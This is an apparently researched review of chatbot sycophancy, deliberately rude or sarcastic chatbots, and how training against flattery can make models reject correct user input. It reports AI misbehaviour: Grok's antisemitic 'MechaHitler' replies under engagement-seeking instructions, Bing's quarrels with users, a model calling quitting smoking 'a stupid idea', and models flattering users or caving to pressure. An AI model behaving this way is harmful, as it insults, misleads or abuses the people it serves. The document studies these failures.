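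### Do longer replies show thought or irritation?

Hall and Hart interpret the longer replies as a sign of cognitive engagement, which means working through a problem and trying to explain it. That is plausible, especially as people said they learned more. But self-reports may not reflect actual learning, and Lee points out that the experiment did not test whether anyone made a better decision.

Other causes would produce equally long replies. Suppose the user with the coffee cart writes back after hearing that she would lose $10 a day. Each reply below is 22 words long.

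| Her answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| "The station pitch is only $70 a day. At 40 cups that would leave me $30, so maybe I should start there." | Thought. She uses the criticism and changes the plan. |
| "I walk past that corner every morning and the queue is always long. People will pay for good coffee there, trust me." | Self-defence. She offers a reason for the old plan but doesn't deal with the rent. |
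| "You don't know anything about this street. I asked what you thought of my plan, not for a lecture about the rent." | Irritation. She objects to the chatbot and adds nothing about the plan. |

Self-defence deserves more attention because it can look like careful reasoning while making a person harder to persuade. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes a series of experiments he ran with Jung. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner who tried to change their mind. Some believed the partner was a person and others believed it was an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies.

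People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less. They expressed less explicit disagreement, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons to defend their position. They were also more persuaded. Tomaino's explanation is that arguing makes people retrieve reasons for what they already believe, which strengthens the belief.

If that is right, some of the extra writing people do when a chatbot challenges them could entrench their views instead of improving them. To find out, a researcher would have to check whether their reasons addressed the chatbot's objection, because counting words or even reasons would not show the difference.

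In a private chat, the urge to correct a mistaken chatbot could keep someone typing, but the experiments suggest that it is weaker than the urge to correct a person. When Tomaino and Jung asked people why, many said there was little point in trying to change an AI's position, because an AI can't really hold an opinion or because its position is fixed in advance.

This reluctance depends on what people believe about the AI. Participants became more argumentative when the researchers told them that the AI could be persuaded, or gave them the explicit goal of persuading it. A chatbot that sometimes conceded a point might therefore draw more argument than one that never did. But an honest chatbot should also concede when a user supplies good evidence, so conceding is not in itself a trick. The experiments measured how people argued, not how long they would have kept talking, and did not compare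 a disagreeing AI with an agreeing one.

The policy discussions offer some evidence that disagreement made people reconsider. Participants became less confident in their opinion after 13.9% of discussions with Naveed and Fain's objective version, compared with 3.6% with the baseline. But people changed their opinion ratings about equally often with all four versions, in roughly 37% of discussions. The overall result for falling confidence also narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. Even if the effect is real, losing confidence is an improvement only for people who were too sure to begin with.

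Replies may also be longer because a challenging chatbot may ask more questions. Lee gives the example of someone wondering whether to wait for a partner to get in touch. The validating chatbot says the person's feelings are justified, while the challenging one asks what they might lose by not making contact. People would tend to write more in reply to the question, whether or not they felt challenged.

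A better experiment would give every chatbot the same number of questions and randomly vary whether it agreed or disagreed. It would also compare a courteous version with one that made the same criticism in a mocking tone, to isolate the effect of irritation. Raters who did not know which chatbot a person had used could then mark whether each of the person's replies added new information, answered the objection, repeated the old view, or complained about the chatbot.

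Researchers need to measure people's feelings during the conversation, and not only at the end, as in the experiments on clingy goodbyes. They could also follow up a day or a week later to test what people had learned and ask whether they were glad they had the conversation. If people wrote longer replies because they were thinking, those replies should contain more answers to the objection, and the courteous critic should get longer replies too, not just the mocking one. If people wrote more because they were irritated, the mocking critic should get more complaints and repetition, and people should look back on it less favourably.

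### Whether people come back

The longest of these experiments lasted three weeks and shows how hard it is to measure whether people come back. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* randomly assigned American adults to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, and analysed 1,364 of them. People with a chatbot had four conversations a week, 12 in total, of seven to 20 turns each. They picked topics from a list of situations in which someone had done, or was considering, something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

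About 84% of those assigned a chatbot completed all 12 conversations, and the three groups dropped out at similar rates. The researchers set the schedule, paid participants for their time and added a $10 bonus for finishing, so the similar dropout rates don't show that people are equally happy to return to a chatbot that challenges them. The high completion rate does show that most people will put up with being challenged for three weeks when they are paid to.

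Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot still reported feeling more understood, having more helpful conversations, feeling better afterwards and being more inclined to act on its advice than those who used either of the other chatbots. Over the three weeks, users of both the sycophantic and neutral chatbots came to feel more understood, even though the chatbots did not remember earlier conversations. This feeling grew faster with the sycophantic chatbot.

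By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. This gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than it was for people with the neutral chatbot. People with the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they did not spend detectably less time with other people. These results suggest that a sycophantic chatbot would draw people back for advice, but people who are inclined to return may not do so.

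Chatbots that disagree might do better over a longer period. Lee suggests that people might come to trust a challenging chatbot with extended use. Kirk and colleagues found something similar with warmth, as the gap in ratings between their warmer and colder chatbots shrank over a month. But people also felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, which suggests the opposite. The two experiments varied different things, and neither let people choose how often to return.

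Some benefits of disagreement also take time to appear. If the woman with the coffee cart had received the flattering reply, she might have left delighted and given it five stars. After a month in business, she would have lost $300 and might think differently about the chatbot, if she connected the loss with its advice. A survey at the end of the conversation would miss both the loss and any change in her opinion.

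To measure whether people come back, researchers would need to randomly assign them to versions of an assistant, let them use it freely for several months without paying them per session, and record their visits. They would also need to know whether people had switched to another assistant, because a drop in visits could mean that people were dissatisfied or that they had solved their problem. Averages could hide a split between people who enjoy being challenged and people who leave because of it.

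Companies are much better placed than universities to run such a test. OpenAI already tracks how often people return to ChatGPT, but it has not published a comparison of return rates for more and less agreeable versions. The best evidence is therefore whether people who have talked to a chatbot for a few minutes say they would use it again.

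## What happens when a chatbot is made rude or acerbic on purpose?

Few, if any, of the chatbots in those experiments had instructions to be rude. Some researchers and companies have given chatbots such instructions, and their results are more direct evidence about whether rudeness keeps people talking.

### The case for difficult machines

Cai and colleagues make the fullest case for deliberately antagonistic chatbots in *Antagonistic AI*. They argue that preference training tends to favor comfortable replies, even when others would help people more in the long run. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep their chatbots pleasant, because immediate comfort encourages use. The researchers think people have come to mistake the resulting servility for safety.

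The researchers also point out that people seek discomfort in other settings. The Catholic Church appointed a devil's advocate to argue against proposed saints, and companies use the same technique to test their plans. Exposure therapy has patients face what they fear. If people can benefit from such experiences, a machine might provide some of them. The researchers claim only that antagonism can be useful for certain people in particular contexts. In VentureBeat's *Why does AI have to be nice?*, Ian Arawjo, one of the three researchers, adds that people easily confuse harmlessness with niceness. A chatbot could be free of ethnic bias without being nice to anyone.

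*Antagonistic AI* describes three types of antagonism, which can overlap. The examples here use the coffee cart:

- **Adversarial:** the chatbot competes with the user, and one side's gain is the other's loss. It might play the landlord in a mock negotiation and try to push up the rent.
- **Argumentative:** it opposes the user's ideas, beliefs or values. It might attack her assumption that 40 people a day will buy coffee.
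- **Personal:** it attacks the user's behaviour, appearance or character. It might tell her she has no head for business.

The researchers suggest that an antagonistic chatbot could build resilience, release pent-up emotion, entertain, promote personal or social change, encourage self-reflection, strengthen ideas by challenging them, and bring people together through shared discomfort. They also suggest it could help people develop healthier boundaries in their relationships, presumably by letting them practise standing up to someone difficult.

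Some of these benefits need rudeness more than others. Someone who wants to rehearse a conversation with a hostile relative needs a chatbot that can act hostile. But a chatbot can test a user's assumptions politely, as when the polite critic tells the coffee cart owner that her sales won't cover the rent. This benefit is therefore mainly a reason to train chatbots to disagree. It would justify antagonism only if people learned more from a harsh critic than from a courteous one who made the same point.

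Cai and colleagues set three conditions for using antagonism responsibly:

- **Consent:** users opt in after a thorough briefing and can stop at any moment.
- **Context:** designers take account of the user's mood and circumstances, because a system that helps someone one day may not help them the next.
- **Framing:** the system explains its purpose, or places the hostility in a story or role that gives the user some distance from it.

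### What the workshop could establish

The evidence for the benefits comes from a two-hour workshop and the researchers' own experiments with rude chatbots. They instructed one chatbot, Debbie Downer, to criticize every idea harshly, and one researcher found it useful enough for brainstorming to keep using it regularly. Another, the Yes & Game, insulted players, who had to agree creatively with each insult.

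The researchers also asked GPT-4 to be as antagonistic as possible about a draft of their paper. Its main criticisms were that the draft took ethics too lightly and offered little evidence of any benefit. The researchers felt defensive at first, but then revised the paper. The criticism helped, although a polite version might have helped just as much. Other results were worse, such as when Llama-2, an open model from Meta, told one of the researchers that quitting smoking was "a stupid idea".

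The workshop had 17 participants, recruited through university mailing lists and the researchers' own contacts. Eleven had backgrounds that included computer science. Participants spent five minutes listing how AI systems usually behave, five listing the opposite qualities, and five listing ways those opposites might help people. Extreme qualities seemed to come to mind more easily than mild ones such as "proactive".

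Five teams then each had 45 minutes to design an imaginary product. One team's Holmes.ai would confront users who were about to make a bad decision, such as overspending on food delivery. Another team's Coming-Out Assistant would let young LGBTQ+ people rehearse coming out to a character who reacted badly.

A workshop like this can produce ideas, but it can't show that they work, since nobody used the products. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test efficacy, and they call for controlled trials. They did not measure engagement either. Some of their reasoning suggests that antagonism would reduce use. They note that a system could make people rely less on AI by interrupting them or refusing to cooperate, much as the flippant reply led one of them to put the phone down.

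### Blunt, polite and snarky advice

*Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) came closer to testing whether a sharper manner holds attention. The study analysed responses from 158 people in the United States, each of whom used one of three versions of a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Participants imagined themselves in one situation that mainly affected them, such as planning a fast-food dinner after a diagnosis of high blood pressure, and one that affected society, such as planning to fly when they could take a train.

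Participants typed in their plan, and the chatbot advised against it in one of three styles:

- **Direct (51 people):** it stated what the user should and should not do, as in "You should not eat a large pizza with extra cheese."
- **Polite (55 people):** it made a suggestion and left the choice to the user, as in "have you considered trying a lighter meal".
- **Verbal leakage (52 people):** it seemed to let a criticism slip and then softened it, as in "Oh, you're going for something that might not... uh, support a balanced lifestyle."

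All three versions disagreed with the user, so the experiment compared ways of disagreeing. After each conversation, participants rated the final message on several measures from 1 to 7, some of them taken from research on reactance. The table gives the averages.

| Rating | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Guilt | 2.29 | 2.10 | 2.53 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
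| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Attention and reflection | 3.28 | 3.39 | 3.48 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |

The polite chatbot made people feel the least angry and the least pressured, and they found it the most persuasive. When participants wrote about how the message had affected their intentions, about 33% of answers about the polite chatbot mentioned a change of plan, compared with 22% for verbal leakage and 11% for the direct style.

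But the polite chatbot was also the least surprising. Users called it bland, generic and monotone, and one expected to forget its advice. Cox and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off, because verbal leakage seems more engaging than politeness but causes more reactance.

Verbal leakage divided people. Some found it funny or compared it to a sarcastic friend, and several liked it when the chatbot held them accountable. Others called it "snarky", "crass" or "rude", and one was startled by its "aggression". The direct style got a worse reception, and many of its users said they wouldn't want to engage with the chatbot further. One wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm", despite knowing that its advice was correct.

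The trade-off is weak evidence that provocation raises use. By engagement, Cox and colleagues mean surprise and the feelings people described in their comments, not messages, minutes or return visits. The conversation ended with the chatbot's advice, so nobody could argue back. The surprise score includes feeling startled, which isn't necessarily a sign of interest, and even verbal leakage averaged well below the midpoint of 4. People also rated whether the message grabbed their attention and made them stop and think. This was the closest measure of whether an acerbic tone holds attention, and it did not differ detectably between the three styles.

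Verbal leakage also combined criticism with hesitations such as "um", and people often praised it for sounding human. The hesitations may explain some of its appeal. Cox and colleagues cite an experiment with thousands of users in which adding filler words to a voice assistant increased engagement. Testing a chatbot that says "um" without being snarky would help separate the effect of the hesitations from that of the criticism.

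The direct chatbot was told it need not give reasons, while the other two could explain their advice, so some of the irritation may have come from the missing explanation. Participants were also reacting to single messages about imaginary plans. After ten conversations, the joke might become tiresome, or the polite version might seem even duller.

Rudeness may increase effort in some settings. Cox and colleagues also cite research by Rea and colleagues on a robot that encouraged people to exercise. The impolite version made people feel more competitive and exercise harder, while the polite one seemed friendly but sometimes disingenuous. Participants put the extra effort into the exercise, which they might well endorse, rather than into talking to the robot.

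### Sarcasm as a setting

OpenAI offers sarcasm as an option in ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's early presets included "Cynic". When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it offered "cynical" alongside six other styles. OpenAI's Fidji Simo explained in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that one default could not meet everyone's needs. OpenAI still listed Cynical in September 2026, and its *ChatGPT release notes* for mid-August to the end of October don't mention withdrawing it.

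OpenAI's help page describes the Cynical preset as "sarcastic and dry", with an irreverent tone that is "not hostile". In one sample prompt, a user is worried because someone read their message an hour ago and hasn't answered. The chatbot jokes that the user's brain is inventing plot twists, then says the silence is not "a secret referendum on your worth as a human". This reply teases the user while reassuring them, and is much milder than the mocking replies about the coffee cart.

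The menu also offers frankness without sarcasm through the Candid preset, which is meant to give honest feedback about risks and gaps, along with encouragement. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Someone tired of flattery can therefore ask for franker or cooler replies without asking for mockery.

It is unclear how many people want the mockery. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) says that another preset, Nerdy, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, but gives no figure for Cynical. Even if Cynical's users wrote more than other people, sarcasm might not be the cause, because they chose the preset and may already have been heavier users. To find out, OpenAI would need to offer the preset to a randomly chosen group and compare that whole group's use with everyone else's.

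*Where the goblins came from* also describes how a style can spread beyond the people who select it. During training, OpenAI rewarded replies for fitting the Nerdy personality, but the reward accidentally favored metaphors about creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins received higher scores than other replies to the same problem. OpenAI applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but these mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in replies without that personality.

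According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning does not confine a habit to the setting that rewarded it. Reusing the model's own replies as training examples can then strengthen the habit. The company retired Nerdy in March 2026. Its next model, GPT-5.5, never had the preset but mentioned the creatures even more, because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause.

Mentioning goblins is harmless, but a habit of teasing might spread in the same way. If OpenAI rewarded sarcasm under the Cynical preset, people who never chose that preset could also get a more sarcastic assistant. This is an inference from one odd verbal habit, and hostility may be easier to notice and remove than mentions of goblins.

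Users can encounter coarser language without choosing it. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*, from August 2026, describes the chatbot swearing unprompted during a conversation about a television series. It was condemning a character's actions, not antagonising the user, and the evidence is anecdotal.

### When the manner arrives by default

When Elon Musk's company xAI launched its chatbot Grok in 2023, Musk promised an "edgy" truthteller, according to The New Arab. In 2025 xAI added an "unhinged" voice personality that swore and shouted, which users could select. That July, Grok's public replies on X became hostile even though users had not selected such a mode. It praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Some of the Nazi references were unprompted, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*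 (2025).

xAI said that an update on the night of July 7 had accidentally brought back old instructions, which remained active for 16 hours. The company ran tests to find which instructions were responsible and identified three, which Willison (2025) reproduces. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging".

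xAI said the instructions sometimes led Grok to ignore its core values to make a response engaging, including by expressing "unethical or controversial opinions". It said they also made Grok reinforce views users had already expressed, including hate speech in the same thread. Musk described Grok as "too compliant to user prompts".

The Grok incident is unusually direct evidence that telling a chatbot to be engaging and unafraid to offend can produce hostility. But it is a poor example of a chatbot provoking its own user. The antisemitic replies attacked a group of people, and Grok was being sycophantic when it echoed a user's prejudice. Its replies also appeared in public threads, where they could attract people who reward outrage on social media. xAI's statement gives no figures on whether they drew more responses. After Grok was fixed, some users called for "MechaHitler" to return, so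 some people liked the hostility, but they may not have been the people it targeted.

The fault was in the instructions Grok received before replying, not in a reward during training. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization, told PolitiFact that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond to people". A company that checks a model for antagonism after training would therefore need to check it again whenever the instructions change.

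An earlier chatbot did quarrel with its users, though its maker had not intended it to. In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot insisted to one person that the year was still 2022 and accused them of not being a good user. The quarrels attracted enormous publicity, but Microsoft soon limited conversations to five exchanges, explaining that very long sessions could confuse the model.

### Is it enough that the user asked for it?

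It matters whether a user asked for the antagonism and can switch it off. A coffee cart owner who tells an assistant to tear her business plan apart can expect sharp remarks and stop when she has had enough. If the assistant is antagonistic by default and mocks her without warning, she may take the insult as a serious judgment of her ability.

Cox and colleagues also cite research in which people resisted a machine's commands less when they expected it to be assertive, and suggest that letting users choose a blunt persona could have a similar effect. An antagonistic chatbot that users have chosen might therefore get fewer indignant replies than a normally polite assistant that says the same things.

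The effect of hostile role-play also depends on what users expect. On companion sites such as Character.ai, users can choose a bully or villain as a character in a story. If they send the bully many messages, that would not show that they enjoy insults, because they may be writing to develop the plot or defeat the character. They could also sound furious while having fun.

Cai and colleagues think it is paternalistic to assume that what is good for some people is good for everyone, and they argue that users should bear some responsibility for how they use these tools. Their argument is persuasive when an adult wants sarcastic help with a spreadsheet. They also want restrictions and consent procedures to protect vulnerable users, such as children.

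Even when an adult asks for a rude chatbot, that consent has limits. Cai and colleagues note that someone who wants harsh criticism of their ideas has not agreed to attacks on their identity. Choosing a sarcastic assistant also doesn't mean agreeing to longer conversations. If a company rewarded the assistant for every further message, it could learn to keep users talking when all they had chosen was its style.

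People may also choose a style in one situation and encounter it in another. Changing ChatGPT's personality affects all chats, including existing ones. Someone who selects Cynical for help with coding could get it when writing about a bereavement, unless they change the setting or the assistant adapts its tone. In Cox and colleagues' experiment, one participant who received the verbal leakage style said they would "probably not eat after reading this response" because they would be too upset. The situation was imaginary, but a similar response from a chatbot could be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder.

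Some people may ask for insults because they already think badly of themselves. Suppose a user says he is worthless and tells the assistant to confirm it brutally. Complying would be both antagonistic and sycophantic, because the assistant would be insulting him by agreeing with his false belief. The assistant has no good reason to comply, and the request might be a sign that he needs help.

A designer could try to detect when someone is vulnerable. The workshop teams proposed estimating a user's state from chats, social media or brain-monitoring devices. Cai and colleagues warn that such measurements could be wrong, and recommend letting users report how they feel. Detection could also be used to target people when they are vulnerable. One team's product, Tough Love, would give workers brutal feedback and might use brain monitoring to find when they were most open to suggestion. An employer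 might also choose the harsh style for its workers, leaving them little freedom to refuse it.

A chatbot told to match a user's tone, as Grok was, could also escalate, becoming harsher each time the user did. Someone who agreed to mild teasing might end up receiving serious abuse they never agreed to. Rewarding the chatbot for getting further messages could speed up the escalation. Setting a maximum severity at the start would prevent this better than relying on the user to become alarmed at each small step.

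Cai and colleagues recommend letting users adjust the severity and stop the exchange immediately, and say designers should consider a calm discussion afterwards. But a stop button helps only people who press it, and in the experiments on clingy goodbyes, many people answered even controlling messages politely. A safer design would end the harsh style after a set time and make the user choose it again, although a company that wanted longer conversations would have a reason to leave it running.

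## Does training against flattery make models contradict users who are right?

It often does in laboratory tests. The rude chatbots described so far had instructions to be rude, but a developer could also produce a contrary assistant by accident. Training too hard against sycophancy can cause overcorrection, in which a model contradicts or lectures users without cause. The evidence comes mainly from small open models answering factual questions, and the damage varies considerably with the method and the task.

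### How far an objection should move an answer

"Agree less" is the wrong target because users are sometimes right. A better one is to change an answer only as far as the user's evidence warrants. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives the amount:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the answer is right / chance of the evidence if it is wrong)

Suppose a model is 80% sure of an answer, so the odds are 4 to 1 in its favour.

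| What the user offers | How much likelier it is if the answer is wrong | New odds | New probability | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?", asked after every answer | Equally likely | 4 to 1 | 80% | Keep the answer |
| A weak objection | Twice as likely | 2 to 1 | 67% | Keep it, with less confidence |
| Strong evidence | Ten times as likely | 0.4 to 1 | 29% | Change it |

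In this example, the answer becomes more likely wrong than right once the evidence is more than four times as likely if the answer is wrong. A model that started out 95% sure, at odds of 19 to 1, would still be 66% sure after the strong evidence and should keep its answer. If there are several possible answers, a model whose confidence has fallen to 29% should switch only to an answer that is now more probable than its original one. Otherwise, it should say it doesn't know.

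The woman with the coffee cart might respond to the projected $10 loss by saying she has a good feeling about the cart, which doesn't change the calculation. But if she sends a lease showing that the rent is $90, not $110, the cart makes a profit of $10 a day, and the assistant should say so.

In real conversations nobody knows these ratios exactly. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, therefore treat Bayes' rule as a standard for judging a model, not a description of how it works. They would judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, whether or not the new answer turns out to be true. For example, a model could reasonably change its answer to match a good textbook, even if the passage it relied on contained a misprint.

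*BASIL* (2025) compares models' probability estimates with the Bayesian result and finds that sycophancy can partly cancel a model's tendency to update too little on evidence. Suppose strong evidence should lower a model's estimate from 80% to 29%, but the model lowers it only to 60%. If the user's insistence then pushes it to 45%, the estimate has improved for a bad reason. Removing the sycophancy would leave the estimate at 60%, which is less accurate.

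### Separating yielding from updating

Many tests of sycophancy count how often a model changes its answer after a user objects. Huang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* that this count treats correcting a mistake the same as giving in to pressure. They replayed about 760,000 scripted exchanges with eleven commercial models and compared each with the same exchange without the objection.

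The results depended heavily on how the user objected. When the user stated the opposite opinion on a moral question, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than without the objection. When the user mildly disputed the verdict without stating another, the increase was only 5 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with an increase of 13 points when the user stated the opposite opinion and 22 when the user mildly disputed the verdict. The models' rankings under the two kinds of objection were almost unrelated. On arithmetic, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without showing any work.

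Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measure the good and bad changes separately. Their test has two turns:

1. The model answers a question on its own.
2. If the answer was correct, the user suggests a wrong one and asks whether the model is sure. A change to a wrong answer counts as unsupported yielding.
3. If the first answer was wrong, the model instead gets a reference note supporting the right one. A change to the right answer counts as rational updating.

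The researchers tried this on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Before further training, average yielding ranged from 17% for Qwen3-8B to 74% for Llama-3.2-3B, and updating ranged from 54% to 64%. When they presented the same note as the user's own claim, updating fell by 7 to 15 points. Most of these models gave in easily to users who had no evidence, yet all of them gave evidence less weight when it came from a user.

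The researchers then trained the models by direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse replies and needs no separate reward model. One version learned to keep correct answers under pressure, another to accept good evidence, and a third to do both. The table shows percentage-point changes for Llama-3.1-8B when tested with the note that did not come from the user.

| Question set | Yielding after resistance training | Updating after resistance training | Yielding after joint training | Updating after joint training |
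|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Little-known facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| True-or-false claims | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Algebra problems | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On the true-or-false claims, resistance training reduced updating more than it reduced yielding. On the little-known facts, both behaviours improved, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Joint training removed most of the damage for this model, though it increased yielding on algebra. Training only to accept evidence raised updating on algebra by 15 points, but also raised yielding by 12.

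Across the four models and four question sets, resistance training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases. In nine of those 12, at least one measure of updating got worse. This count includes even small declines, so it measures how common the trade-off is, not how severe. The other four cases all involved Qwen3-8B, which yielded the least before the training and yielded more after it. Joint training still produced a trade-off in seven of the 16 cases. A simpler method that trained only on the better replies had similar problems.

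The notes in the test always supported the correct answer, so a model that believed every note would get a perfect score for updating. The results therefore don't show whether any of this training taught models to tell good evidence from bad.

The test exposes a gap in narrower tests. Naveed and Fain's "objective" chatbot did well against a user who always supported a wrong answer, but a chatbot that ignored every user could have done the same.

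### Rejecting correct suggestions

Having the user suggest the right answer is a more direct check for overcorrection. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 questions a model had got wrong and added a message in which the user tentatively offered the correct answer. Models trained on examples of disagreeing with mistaken users accepted only 27–47% of these corrections.

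The researchers' own method, SMART, did better, at 65–80%. It searches many possible chains of reasoning, then trains the model with rewards for the final answer and for each step that reduces uncertainty about the right answer. Rewarding only the final answer gave 36–50%.

Ordinary models asked to think step by step accepted users' correct suggestions 61–75% of the time, close to SMART's rate. But they also remained highly sycophantic when the user was wrong, so they were mostly accepting suggestions whether or not they were correct. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) similarly finds that a model willing to update its answers doesn't necessarily do so selectively.

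Beigi and colleagues do not report how often the models accepted corrections without special training or prompting, so we can't tell how much of the rejection the training caused. The simulated user also gave no reason and admitted to being unsure, so by the standard of the odds example, a confident model could reasonably keep its answer. But these models got only about half of the questions right without any pressure, so they had little reason for confidence. They were also small and old (LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B date from 2023, and Qwen2.5-7B from 2024), so the exact percentages may not hold for current assistants.

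Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, looked for the same problem by testing both sides of each topic. In one trial the user thinks cats are better than dogs, and in another the user thinks the reverse. On seven of 25 topics, Llama-3-8B agreed with whichever side the user took, at an average rate of 93%. Testing both sides also avoids mistaking a consistent preference for sycophancy. For example, the model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films, but it usually disagreed with the opposite view.

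Buchan then adjusted the model's internal activity along a direction meant to reduce agreement. Sycophantic agreement fell by 89%, while agreement with established facts, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 14% from about the same starting level. When the prompt no longer presented the user as a friend, a weaker adjustment still cut agreement with such facts from 100% to 70%.

A test with only false statements would have missed this, because the model already rejected nearly all of them. The experiment studied one small model and changed its activity while it was writing, rather than training it. But the method also offers an easy check on training, since a model that has improved should still agree when the user says something true.

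Developers can also build that check into the training data. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), an experiment on two other small models, turned each trivia question into two training examples. It rewarded disagreement when the user's answer was wrong and agreement when it was right, to stop the model from learning to disagree every time.

### Why suppression can make a model stubborn

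Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that models defer to users on factual questions because they generally revise their answers using whatever information a conversation contains, which is mostly useful. Sycophancy is usually explained as a bid for approval. The researchers gave four commercial models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence endorsing a wrong option. The models followed the sentence more often when it cited a professor or textbook than when it gave the user's own opinion.

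The results were similar whether the user would see the answer or only a private grader would. This is evidence against the idea that the models were adjusting their answers to please an audience, but earlier training on human approval could still have created the behavior.

In another comparison, half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of the suggestions when they came from the user and 98% when they came from a source described as trustworthy. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 21% and 27%. Opus 5 would look much better on a test of sycophancy alone, but it resisted users' suggestions partly because it tended not to revise its answers for anyone.

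The researchers also gave the models instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only the user. These reduced reliance on trustworthy sources as well, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

Shapira and colleagues identified 1,000 weights that supported sycophantic answers in each of two open models and set them to zero. Weights are the numbers that determine a model's calculations, and these models have billions of them. After the change, Llama-3.1-8B gave in to pushback on one set of questions 49% of the time, down from 85%, while its scores on general tests stayed much the same. But it also became less responsive to reliable sources, including when they were correcting a mistake.

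Their measurements can be converted into the odds used above. Before the change, a user's bare claim that a wrong option was correct multiplied the odds of that option by about 270 on average, and the same claim from a reliable source multiplied them by about 660. After the change, the multipliers were about 38 and 48. The model had become much harder to mislead, but it also distinguished less between the user and the reliable source, whose multiplier was now only 1.3 times the user's, compared with 2.5 times before.

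The results were better for the other model, Qwen2.5-7B. The influence of users' false claims fell by 42%, measured in log-odds, while that of reliable sources' correct claims fell by 25%. Suppression can therefore be partly selective, even when it isn't designed to protect useful updating.

When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, 30–39% of the weights it selected matched those from the original search. The match was only about 1% when they searched for weights involved in plain factual recall, and 70–85% when they repeated the original search with new examples. The two behaviours therefore share some weights, but far from all, and a more precise method might separate them.

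Ma and colleagues report even more overlap. Of the 50 artificial neurons most involved in yielding, 38–90% were also among the 50 most involved in updating, depending on the model and question set. The internal directions for the two behaviours also pointed partly the same way. But each direction was computed by comparing the model's activity with and without a follow-up message, so some of that similarity may come from the model receiving any second message.

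Removing the 1,000 weights had no consistent effect on excessive praise for users' work or on validation of their personal choices, which fits the earlier evidence that false agreement and praise are separate inside a model.

### Giving the model room to reconsider

In their comparisons, Shapira and colleagues asked models only for the letter of an option. A model that can work through the question again may behave differently. Ook Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, tested this with four small open models. Each answered a multiple-choice question, and the user then said, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Before giving its final answer, the model could write either a short reply or a long one, with limits set in tokens (words or pieces of words).

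| Model and questions | Reply limit (tokens) | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, academic subjects | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, academic subjects | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, academic subjects | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, academic subjects | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, school science | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
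| Qwen3-4B, school science | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |

Longer replies greatly increased how often the models corrected wrong answers and had much less effect on how often they abandoned right ones. The user's objection contained no evidence, but it prompted the models to redo the work, which sometimes gave them a reason to change their answer. Training a model never to change its answer after such an objection would prevent these corrections.

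Whether an objection helps overall depends on how often the model was right to start with. If *a* is the share of right first answers, *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* the share of right answers it abandons, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

With long replies, Qwen3-4B started with 660 right answers out of 1,000 on academic subjects. It corrected 147 of its 340 wrong answers and abandoned 90 right ones, for a net gain of 57. If a model corrects a share c of its wrong answers and abandons a share k of its right ones, the gain disappears when its starting accuracy reaches c / (c + k), which is 76% here. Above that level, the same rates would produce a net loss, because a more accurate model has more right answers to lose.

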